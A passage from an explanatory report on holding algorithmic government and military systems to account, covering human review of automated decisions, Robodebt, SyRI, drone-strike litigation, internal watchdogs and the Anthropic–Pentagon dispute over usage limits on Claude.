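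The civil servants took part soon after the childcare-benefits scandal, which may have made them unusually wary. The experiments also compared responses to advice from an algorithm and from a human expert, so they do not show that people reject bad advice. A reviewer who defers equally to both will still approve the machine's errors. The result on stereotypes suggests also comparing how often reviewers reject the machine's advice for each ethnic group, because correcting its mistakes about some people but not others could make a biased system worse.

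In *Bias in the Loop*, Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check suggestions from an AI system. Some had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. Those who had to supply corrections accepted more wrong suggestions. Paying people for accuracy had no consistent effect, and people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. This was routine data work, not targeting, but many agencies impose similar extra work by demanding a written explanation only from a reviewer who rejects the machine's output.

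Seeing the system's answer first can also weaken a review. In two experiments by Ujué Agudo and colleagues (2024), participants judged whether defendants were guilty, with help from a supposed AI system that was sometimes wrong. They made more mistakes if they saw its answer before forming their own opinion. An agency can therefore have reviewers record a judgment before the score appears. This takes longer, and it only works if reviewers can see the evidence.

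### Whether to require human review

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies from around the world that call for human oversight and argued that such requirements can do harm. The research he reviewed suggested that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. Reviewers often miss the algorithm's errors, and sometimes override it when it is right.

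His second argument is that a promise of human review makes it easier to adopt a system that a legislature or the public might otherwise refuse. It can also shift the blame for an error from the agency and the company that built the system to a junior official. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its form of review works. The public could then approve or reject the plan.

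The best evidence that human reviewers can catch a system's errors comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, the software miscalculated some of the scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

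But these workers had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they had a way to tell that a score was wrong. An officer who has only a name, a score and 20 seconds has no way to check. The hotline result also meets Green's condition, because it is evidence about a particular form of review. The remaining dispute is over who has to produce such evidence, and when. If a government can start using a system before that evidence exists, overseers may spend years proving that the review does not work. Before approving a system, a legislature could require a test with planted errors and set in advance the minimum share that reviewers must catch.

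### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats use the phrase "meaningful human control" for the standard that a token approval fails to meet. Article 36, a British disarmament group, popularised it in 2013. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) defined it more exactly with two conditions. The system must respond to the reasons that the people responsible for it consider relevant, and each outcome must be traceable to at least one person who understood the system and their own responsibility for its effects.

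If the officers' testimony is right, Lavender's use fell short on both counts. The laws of war presume that a person is a civilian when there is doubt, so membership of a chat group is not a reason to kill someone. An officer who had not seen the evidence could not have understood why Lavender selected the name. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview on the German site netzpolitik.org, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that goes further and concludes that the system violates international humanitarian law.

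Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) would require armies to keep the speed and scale of their operations within what users can mentally handle. It adds that an army whose own choice of system leaves too little time to verify targets cannot use that as an excuse. Under this rule, a commander who received 37,000 names would have to hire more analysts, strike fewer people or wait. The main counterargument is that an enemy may move within minutes and the law requires only feasible precautions. That could justify a quick decision about a rocket crew preparing to fire, but it would hardly justify one about a man asleep at home whose name has been on a list for a week.

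States have been negotiating on autonomous weapons in a United Nations expert group in Geneva. The group's draft text for its 2026 sessions calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To achieve this, states would limit the types of target a weapon may attack and the duration, area and scale of its use. An overseer could check such limits against the mission file of a drone like those used near Bakhmut, even if the drone sent back no video.

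The draft covers only autonomous weapons. Even a binding version would not cover Lavender, because Lavender draws up names and people approve them and carry out the strikes. The UN held separate talks on other military uses of AI in June 2026, and Human Rights Watch wrote its briefing for those talks. A government can therefore support strict control of autonomous weapons while its officers approve a machine's list in seconds.

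### Reasons in the Flock search log

Police databases often rely on a different kind of human check, which requires officers to type a reason for each search. The log is supposed to deter misuse and let an auditor find it later. On Flock's network of number-plate cameras, the reasons are often too vague for that. An officer could type "investigation" whether working on a murder inquiry or pursuing a private grudge. Sania and colleagues report that Flock itself cannot detect abuse by its users.

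Reviewers can still learn a lot from the logs when officers record their real reasons. 404 Media reported that in May 2025 a Texas officer searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman and gave as the reason that she had had an abortion. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, later analysed about 12 million searches by more than 3,900 agencies and found hundreds connected with protests, from more than 50 agencies. That count is a minimum, because searching the logs for "protest" misses any protest-related search that an officer labelled "investigation".

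A specific reason can also be false. The police chief of Sedgwick, Kansas, used the cameras 228 times to follow his former girlfriend and her new partner. The reasons he entered included a missing child and drug investigations. An automatic filter that rejected vague entries would have accepted these reasons.

An auditor therefore has to compare the log with records that the officer did not write for the log. In a random sample of 200 searches, the auditor could count how many have a case number, how many of those cases were already open when the search was made, and how many case files mention the vehicle. If 60 of the 200 have no matching case, the share in the whole log is probably between 24% and 36%. Some of these searches may have an innocent explanation, such as an emergency call that never became a case, so the auditor should check them against dispatch records before accusing anyone.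 A random sample could easily miss an officer who follows one person, but sorting the whole log by officer and number plate would show repeated searches for the same car.

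## Bring the case before someone who can stop it

Auditors usually have to take their findings to a body that can act on them, and every such body has a weakness that some government has exploited.

| Body | What it can do | What it needs to begin | How governments avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tribunal for individual decisions | Cancel or change one decision | An appeal by the person affected | Accept the loss and treat everyone else as before |
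| Court | Declare a practice unlawful, halt it, award money | A claimant with a personal stake and a live dispute | Settle with the claimant, plead secrecy, or argue that judges may not decide |
| International human-rights court | Find a violation and award money | A victim who has already tried the domestic courts | Ignore the judgment |
| Ombudsman | Investigate, recommend, publish | A complaint or its own decision | Give it false or incomplete information |
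| Public inquiry | Compel testimony, publish findings | A decision by the government or parliament | Refuse to set one up |
| Prosecutor or court martial | Charge and punish individuals | Proof of one person's crime | Keep the investigation inside the force |
| Internal watchdog | Read files, recommend changes | Complaints, and staff to handle them | Cut the staff |

Australia's Robodebt scheme came before nearly all the domestic bodies on this list. The scheme outlasted most of them.

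### How Robodebt invented debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. Welfare payments there depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The Department of Human Services took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with the fortnightly income the person had reported. If the two differed, it sent a letter asking the person to explain. The department billed anyone who couldn't explain the difference or who never received the letter.

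Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work to study. In each of the other 13 fortnights, she correctly reports no income and receives a $500 benefit, which would fall by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above $400. The software averages her $26,000 income over the whole year, which gives $1,000 a fortnight. At that income the benefit would have been only $200, so the software calculates an overpayment of $300 in each of the 13 fortnights. Although she owes nothing, she gets a bill for $3,900, perhaps with a 10% penalty.

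Something similar happened to Deanna Amato, who moved from full-time work to study in the middle of a tax year. In 2018 the department demanded $2,924.28 from her plus a penalty of $291.10. Brumby-Rendell (2019) shows in *Written Submissions of the Applicant* that the department had paid her only $2,882.20 in the months concerned. It demanded more than it had paid because it included a fortnight in which she received no benefit. The letters went to an old address, and she learned of the debt only after the department had taken her tax refund of $1,709.87.

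Errors of this kind were predictable. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the data for the later public inquiry, wrote on the blog Austaxpolicy that among recipients with earnings, the share whose income was stable over a year ranged from under 3% to 10%, depending on the benefit. In 2014 the department itself compared averaged debts with debts that staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95% differed.

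Before Robodebt, staff who got no answer from a recipient asked the employer or the bank for the real figures. Dropping that step let the department go from about 20,000 possible debts a year to 20,000 a week. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them.

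### Losing quietly

The department began losing cases early. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. He told the department to recalculate the debt from fortnightly pay records. A department lawyer reviewed the decision and found no legal error and no grounds for appeal.

The department then kept averaging, which it could do because the tribunal's first-level decisions were unpublished and not binding in other cases. An appeal to the second level would have made the reasoning public, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains, and a further appeal could have led to a Federal Court ruling that the department had to follow everywhere. The department accepted each defeat instead, which kept its losses from becoming precedent, and did not tell other tribunal members about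 them. In one 2018 case, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, dropped an appeal that had already begun, after internal legal advice pointed out that it would make the question of legality public.

Officials later said they hadn't appealed because they felt free to prefer the decisions of tribunal members who had accepted averaging, and because an appeal would have been stressful for the recipient. But the disagreement among tribunal members was a good argument for appealing, since only a higher body could settle it. The public inquiry was openly cynical about the officials' concern for the recipient.

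A legislator could look for this tactic, which an agency's win rate would not reveal, in a list of every case the agency lost and did not appeal, with its lawyers' notes on why. If the same reasoning appears in the notes on several cases, the agency has known about the problem since the first of them.

### Two test cases

Few recipients reached a tribunal. Browne and Brumby-Rendell (2020) report in *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* that only 1.1% of debts went through a formal internal review. They worked for Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, and wanted a ruling from a court whose decisions the department could not ignore.

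Their first client, Madeleine Masterton, sued in February 2019 over a debt of $3,725.04. Within a week the department had cut it to $602.87. It then recalculated the debt without averaging, arrived at zero, and argued that the court had nothing left to decide. An agency can do the same with any individual claimant, because dropping one debt costs very little compared with losing the whole scheme.

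The lawyers responded by filing a second case, for Amato, in June. The department obtained her payslips and found that it had overpaid her by $1.48, which it waived. Calculations later released under a freedom-of-information request showed that it had underpaid her by more than $480. Her case was already listed for a hearing in December, and she was also claiming interest on the tax refund, so a dispute about money remained even after the department had returned the refund.

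The Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser on litigation, had advised in September that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. On 19 November, eight days after Amato's lawyers filed their argument, news broke that the department would stop raising debts from averages alone. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) reports that on 25 November the government conceded that the debt, the penalty and the seizure of the refund had all been unlawful. Two days later, with both sides' consent, the Federal Court declared the same. The reasoning was that officials had no evidence that Amato earned the same amount every fortnight, and her own reports were evidence that she didn't.

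The scheme ended nine months after Masterton filed her claim. Carney's ruling had come two years before she filed, so most of the delay came before anyone got a case into court. Suing the government over a $3,000 debt makes no financial sense for one person. A legal-aid office with several similar clients can justify the cost because the case could help all of them, and it can bring the next client's case if the agency settles the first to avoid a ruling.

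### The watchdogs

Australia held a full inquiry only after a change of government in 2022. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, many about bodies that should have stopped the scheme. The table draws on the *Summary of the report* from the Attorney-General's Department.

| Watchdog | What it did | What the commission criticised |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative Appeals Tribunal | Ruled against averaging in individual cases | Important first-level rulings stayed unpublished |
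| Commonwealth Ombudsman | Investigated from January 2017 and reported in April | It did not examine legality properly, get legal advice or compel answers when the department's were plainly incomplete |
| Information Commissioner | Carried out three narrow privacy assessments | It could have opened an investigation, with power to demand documents |
| Office of Legal Services Coordination, which monitors government legal work | Asked whether the scheme raised a significant legal issue | It dropped the matter after a conversation with the department's chief lawyer that nobody wrote down |

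The Ombudsman's failure did the most damage. Officials at the Department of Social Services had had legal advice since 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. They gave the Ombudsman that advice along with newer advice to the contrary, and a false explanation of why the two differed. Officials at Human Services treated the wording of the Ombudsman's report as negotiable. The Ombudsman concluded that the system was operating lawfully, and the department resumed work. An investigation that finds nothing wrong can be worse than no investigation, because the minister can cite it to defend the system.

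Robodebt also cost the government more than it saved. The government had budgeted for savings of $4.772 billion by mid-2022, but the scheme saved about $406 million and cost about $971 million to run, suspend and unwind.

The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's new National Anti-Corruption Commission, which declined in June 2024 to investigate. It reversed that decision after criticism of how it had handled a conflict of interest, and began investigating in April 2025. Its *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled colleagues in the other department while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister in 2015 and later prime minister. The Royal Commission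 had found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking an obvious question, which does not amount to corruption.

Neither official will face trial on these findings, because the most important admissions came from compulsory questioning and criminal courts are not allowed to use them. Anyone planning an inquiry has to weigh this early, since compelling witnesses to answer can also protect them from prosecution.

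### Compensation

The government refunded what it had taken, and in 2021 it settled a class action for about $112 million in addition to the refunds. The Royal Commission later published thousands of internal documents that the claimants' lawyers did not have when they settled. The documents supported a much more serious claim, misfeasance in public office. To prove it, a claimant has to show that an official knew an act was unlawful, or did not care whether it was, and knew or did not care that it would probably hurt people.

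Two members of the original class action used the new evidence to challenge the 2021 settlement, which led to a second settlement that the court approved on 23 June 2026. The judge called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration". The government will pay up to $548.5 million more: $475 million in compensation, up to $60 million to administer it and up to $13.5 million in legal costs. People whose money the government took can choose a flat $1,750 without proving anything. Those who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can get $1,000 if they show some loss. Anyone with greater losses can ask for an individual assessment, which is capped at $50,000 for psychiatric illness. Some close relatives of people who died can also claim if the debt contributed to the death and they became mentally ill as a result.

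Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people had registered. After $35 million goes to the company that funded the challenge, about $3,500 is left for each of them on average. The Federal Court of Australia expects the last individual claims to be paid by July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began. The payment compensates someone who sold a car in 2017 to pay a debt that did not exist, but it hardly remedies the harm.

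### SyRI, a fast success

Dutch campaigners stopped a comparable system in less than two years. SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, "system risk indication") linked tax, benefits, housing and other records, and flagged people who might be committing fraud. Authorities mostly used it in poor neighbourhoods. Two individuals and five organisations, including a lawyers' human-rights committee and a national council of benefit claimants, sued in 2018.

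The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, published on 5 February 2020, reports the court's finding that the law behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the convention, which protects private life. The court accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim and that the state may use new technology for it. But the state would not reveal the risk model or its indicators, so neither the court nor the people flagged could check how it worked. According to ESCR-Net's summary, the court weighed the government's interests against the intrusion on privacy. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

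The claimants made three good choices. They challenged the law itself, so they didn't have to prove that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone, which would have required data the state was withholding. They used a Dutch rule that lets organisations sue in the public interest, so the state couldn't end the case by cancelling one person's debt. They also brought in Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extreme poverty, whose brief to the court warned of the threat to the rights of the poorest, according to the American Society of International Law.

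The victory was narrow because it removed only one law, and the tax authority's childcare-benefit model operated under another. A government that loses because its law has too few safeguards can also write a new law that improves them or only appears to. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a new act on data-sharing between public bodies, which its critics call "Super SyRI".

### Glukhin v. Russia, a judgment without effect

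In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him on Telegram, identified him, and stopped him in the metro a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €280, for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration.

Glukhin believed that police had used face recognition both to identify him and to find him on the Moscow metro, whose system is now called Sfera. He could not prove it, because Russian law did not require police to record such searches or show him the record. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (July 2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted his account because police had found him remarkably quickly, the government offered no other explanation, and the state was responsible for the lack of records. The court found that using such intrusive technology against a peaceful protester could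 not be necessary in a democratic society. It held that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression, and awarded him €9,800 plus costs.

The judgment changed nothing in Moscow, where Sfera kept expanding. The Council of Europe had expelled Russia in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia had passed a law against carrying out the court's later judgments. The court could still hear the case because the events happened before the expulsion, but it has no police or bailiffs to enforce its judgments. The judgment matters more in the 46 remaining member countries, where a claimant can use it to argue that a missing search log should count against the police.

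### Why cases over killings fail

Courts are much more reluctant to rule on lethal force abroad. In the United States, a judge can dismiss such a case on any of four grounds without deciding whether the killing was lawful.

- **Secrecy.** The government can withhold evidence if disclosure would endanger national security, and the case may collapse without it.
- **Standing.** The claimant must have suffered a personal injury or be about to suffer one.
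- **Immunity.** Nobody can sue the state without its consent. Congress has not consented to damages claims that arise in a foreign country, or from combat in wartime.
- **Political questions.** Judges leave a matter to the president and Congress if the Constitution assigns it to them, or if no legal standard exists for deciding it.

Nasser al-Aulaqi met two of these obstacles in 2010, when he sued to stop the government from killing his son Anwar, an American preacher in Yemen whom officials accused of helping to plan al-Qaeda attacks. Judge John Bates ruled that the father had no standing because Anwar could have gone to court himself. He also ruled that the decision to target someone abroad was a political question, and admitted that this conclusion was "somewhat unsettling". A drone killed Anwar in September 2011. Two weeks later, another killed Anwar's 16-year-old son, Abdulrahman, who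 the government said was not the target.

The family then sued for damages. In 2014 a different judge, Rosemary Collyer, ruled that courts could hear such a claim from American citizens, but she dismissed the family's case because no law allowed damages against the officials responsible.

Faisal bin Ali Jaber asked only for a declaration that a strike on the Yemeni village of Khashamir was unlawful. The strike, on 29 August 2012, had killed two of his relatives, a policeman and an imam who had preached against al-Qaeda. An appeals court in Washington refused in June 2017, reasoning that judges would have to second-guess a military decision. Judge Janice Rogers Brown followed precedent in writing that ruling, but in a separate opinion she called congressional oversight "a joke" and asked who would check the power to order such strikes if judges would not.

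The Israeli Supreme Court ruled on targeted killings in 2006 despite serious reasons for judicial restraint. Judges see the intelligence late or never, they decide with hindsight, and an enemy could use lawsuits to learn how an army chooses its targets. The court still required strong evidence about the person's role, arrest where feasible, proportionate harm to bystanders and an independent investigation afterwards. Legal standards for such decisions therefore exist, but there is reason to doubt that they work, since Israeli officers have reported 20-second checks of the names Lavender produced.

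Jaber's family also sued in Germany. Signals between American drones and their pilots pass through a relay station at Ramstein, a US air base in the south-west of the country. In 2019 an appeals court in Münster told the German government to find out whether strikes that relied on Ramstein complied with international law, and to press the United States to comply if they did not. A higher court reversed the ruling in 2020.

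In July 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected the family's complaint, but it held that Germany must protect even foreigners abroad if the case has a sufficient connection to German state authority and there is a serious danger of systematic violations of international law. The complaint failed on the second condition. The court gave the government wide latitude in judging what the law of war allows, and did not find enough evidence that American targeting rules were systematically unlawful.

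The test is useful but somewhat circular, because the United States holds most of the evidence of a systematic violation and keeps it secret. A claimant would need evidence the Jaber family lacked, such as leaked rules, testimony from several officers, or reliable records of many strikes that show the same fault.

Suits for documents avoid several of these obstacles. Anyone who has requested a record and been refused has standing, and the judge doesn't have to rule on the strike. Civil-liberties groups used this kind of suit to make some progress toward obtaining the secret legal memo on the boat strikes. Killings at home are also easier to bring to court, because the law-enforcement standard applies and witnesses live nearby. But somebody has to investigate, and in Haiti the authorities do not appear to have investigated deaths in drone operations.

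### Tudun Biri

Soldiers occasionally face charges. On 3 December 2023, a Nigerian army drone bombed people celebrating the Prophet Muhammad's birthday in Tudun Biri, a village in the northern state of Kaduna. A second bomb hit villagers who had come to help the wounded. Officials counted at least 85 dead, while Amnesty International put the number above 120. The army admitted the strike within two days and said it had mistaken the crowd for bandits. In May 2024, the military said it would court-martial two of its personnel.

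This was possible partly because the drone was remotely piloted, so the army could establish who had watched the screen and who had given the order. It also helped that the dead were Nigerians in an accessible village, and that the president, the state governor and religious leaders all demanded answers. By contrast, the Pentagon punished nobody for the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed ten civilians, seven of them children. It did admit the mistake, after *The New York Times* had investigated, and offered compensation.

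Charges do not guarantee a conviction, and a court martial keeps the case inside the force that did the killing. Two defendants are also few for a strike that people had to propose, confirm and repeat. The charge sheet and the verdict would show whether the prosecution reached the people who approved the target or only those who released the bombs.

### The responsibility gap

If the drone at Tudun Biri had chosen the crowd itself, it is unclear whom the army could have charged. A responsibility gap exists when harm is done and no person meets the legal conditions for being answerable. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines whose makers cannot predict what they will do because the machines learn. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007, arguing that the programmer may have warned that the weapon would make mistakes, the commander did not choose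 the target, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine.

Command responsibility is hard to apply to autonomous weapons. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, military commanders are criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. But somebody must first have committed a crime, and a machine cannot do so because it has no guilty mind. The rule is hard to apply even to human troops. In 2018 the court's appeal judges acquitted the Congolese commander Jean-Pierre Bemba of crimes his soldiers had committed in a neighbouring country, partly because the trial judges had given too little weight to the limits on what a distant commander could do.

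Prosecutors can instead charge the commander directly, for launching a weapon knowing it would hit civilians. Suppose a drone attacks the wrong target 5% of the time in tests. The commander can say he expected any single launch to go well. Over 40 launches, however, he should expect two attacks on the wrong target, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%. Whether that counts as knowledge in the legal sense is disputed, because the court's statute generally requires awareness that the result will follow in the ordinary course of events. He would be easier to prosecute under a national law that also punished recklessness.

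Supporters of autonomy reply that machines could make blame easier to assign. A weapon can record who switched it on, the area it was set to search, its camera footage and its confidence score for each target, whereas a soldier may forget, lie or die. This argument is good for weapons whose logs survive, but not for drones like those used near Bakhmut. A log also can't show why a neural network mistook a wedding for a convoy, but a criminal court doesn't need that explanation to decide what the people involved knew. It can use the test reports, the launch order and the record of earlier mistakes.

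Robodebt suggests that a responsibility gap can arise without advanced technology. Its software did simple division, yet the scheme wronged some 433,000 people. No official has faced trial, because the knowledge was spread among many officials in two departments. One understood the legal advice, another wrote the Cabinet paper and a third ran the computers. Because of such gaps, some legal scholars, including Rebecca Crootof, would make the state pay for serious harm by autonomous weapons whether or not anyone was at fault. Victims would get compensation sooner, but a rich state could treat the payments as a routine expense.

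### Watchdogs inside the government

Internal watchdogs can act before a case reaches court. They don't need legal standing, they can read classified files, and filing a complaint with them is free. Their weakness is that they are part of the organisation they oversee.

The US Department of Homeland Security had three such offices for people affected by its work. The largest, the Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, had about 150 staff. It investigated complaints about matters such as medical care in detention, use of force and discrimination. It also advised on new technology before agencies adopted it, but it could not order an agency to do anything.

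In March 2025 the department moved to dismiss nearly everyone in all three. A spokeswoman said the offices had obstructed immigration enforcement with "bureaucratic hurdles". ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported that almost 600 civil-rights investigations had been frozen. Three non-profit groups sued in April, arguing that only Congress could abolish offices it had created. The department then said the offices still existed and would perform their legally required functions.

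Congress required the department to have a civil-rights officer who reviews complaints, but it set no minimum number of investigators and no deadline for finishing a case. This flaw in the law lets a department technically comply with only a handful of people. The department can also argue, correctly, that its inspector general still investigates misconduct, but inspectors general concentrate on fraud, waste and crime, and take up few individual complaints.

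Inspectors general are not secure either. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them at other agencies without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and the reasons that the law requires. In September a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone, because the president could have given notice and dismissed them again.

ICE officers began using a face-recognition app, Mobile Fortify, two months after the cuts at Homeland Security. People the app misidentified could still complain to the department's civil-rights office. To find out what happened to those complaints, Congress would have to ask how many the office received each month before and after March 2025, how many it opened for investigation, how many it closed without interviewing anyone, and how many investigators it had left.

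## Use pressure from outside the state

A government that has weakened its own oversight bodies may still depend on outsiders it cannot dismiss, such as a foreign company that runs its servers or a state that licenses the parts for its drones. Each is a veto player if the operation would stop without its cooperation.

An outsider's power depends on what it can withhold and how quickly the government can replace it. Suppose a police force has 600 explosive drones in store, uses 50 a month and would need nine months to find another maker. If the supplier stops deliveries, the stock lasts twelve months, so the force doesn't run out. If it uses 200 a month, the stock lasts three months and the force goes without for six. A government can't stockpile a cloud service, so it has no reserve to use while it looks for another provider.

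| Outsider | What it can withhold | How a government gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Software supplier | New versions, support, any service it runs itself | Buys from a rival, or keeps using the copies it has |
| Exporting state | Licences for weapons, parts and advisers | Finds another exporter, makes the part at home, or smuggles it |
| Donor | Money, training, equipment | Pays from its own budget or finds another donor |
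| Treaty partners | Agreement to common rules | Blocks the treaty, stays out or leaves |

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

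The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out how the dispute began. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

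Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

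Amodei refused on 26 February, giving different reasons for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the best AI systems were still too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He did not oppose such weapons in principle and said they might prove critical for national defence. He objected more fundamentally to mass surveillance, because American agencies can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble these records into a full picture of anyone's life. Much of what he feared was therefore lawful, so a promise to obey the law would not have prevented it.

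On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He announced the supply-chain designation and barred every company that does business with the military from commercial dealings with Anthropic.

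The formal designation followed on 3 March. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Amodei, had written the memo describing Anthropic as a threat. On the morning of 4 March, he emailed Amodei new contract language and said "we are very close here".

### The two rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations under them in different courts. It sued in both on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. The two courts also reached opposite results in their final rulings.

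| | California, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Manipulation by "any person" |
| Whether motive matters | Yes, and nothing suggested that Anthropic would sabotage Claude | No, only what the company does to its product |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
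| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands, by two votes to one |

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not do this. Once a copy of Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can't read the questions put to it, change it or shut it down. The government largely abandoned the memo's claim and argued instead that it could no longer trust the company.

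The appeals court found a risk even without remote access. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use systems "trapped in amber". The Pentagon also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports in the court record linked the exchange to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

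Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deception, and that a company openly enforcing its contract terms was not deceiving anyone. She warned that, under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major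 cases since 2018. The designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force.

### Whether a company should set the limits

The main objection to Anthropic's position is that it is undemocratic. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, said that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. A company can also change its limits without asking anyone, as Anthropic did when it gave up most of its restrictions, and it can refuse to help with good operations as well as bad ones.

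This objection is strongest against an arrangement that Michael described in court papers. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to either limit. An army can't reasonably wait for a supplier to answer a call during a missile attack.

The objection is weaker against limits that both sides know before they sign. A government that dislikes them can buy elsewhere. Amodei wrote that this was the Pentagon's prerogative and offered to help it switch. Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose any vendor. She ruled against the government because it had gone much further, by banning Anthropic from every agency and trying to cut it off from defence contractors' other business.

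Hegseth and Amodei both appealed to democracy, but Congress had passed no law against fully autonomous weapons and had left agencies free to buy Americans' data. The two men were therefore arguing over choices that legislators could have made.

Anthropic's two limits would also have protected fewer people than the publicity suggested. They did not cover mass surveillance of foreigners, and they probably would not have ruled out a system like Lavender, because a person approves each name. Anthropic could not detect a breach because it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. Contract limits like these are more useful to someone who can compare the Pentagon's own records with the contract.

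### Rival suppliers

Hegseth was right about the other vendors. OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. It said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. Amodei dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. Outsiders would need to see the whole contract to judge who was right, especially any clause that lets the Pentagon use the technology in any way the law allows.

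Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but in a personal capacity. Their employers could have done far more by refusing the same terms, because the Pentagon would then have had few comparable models to turn to. When one of several suppliers refuses, the government loses only the time it takes to switch, which the Pentagon put at no more than six months.

Replacing a supplier is harder when its product is clearly the best. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it offered to selected organisations for finding and fixing security flaws. Judge Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it, and senior White House officials discussed working with the company they had banned seven weeks earlier. But this advantage may last only until a rival catches up. Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, and a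 supplier that the state can compel has no veto, however good its product is.

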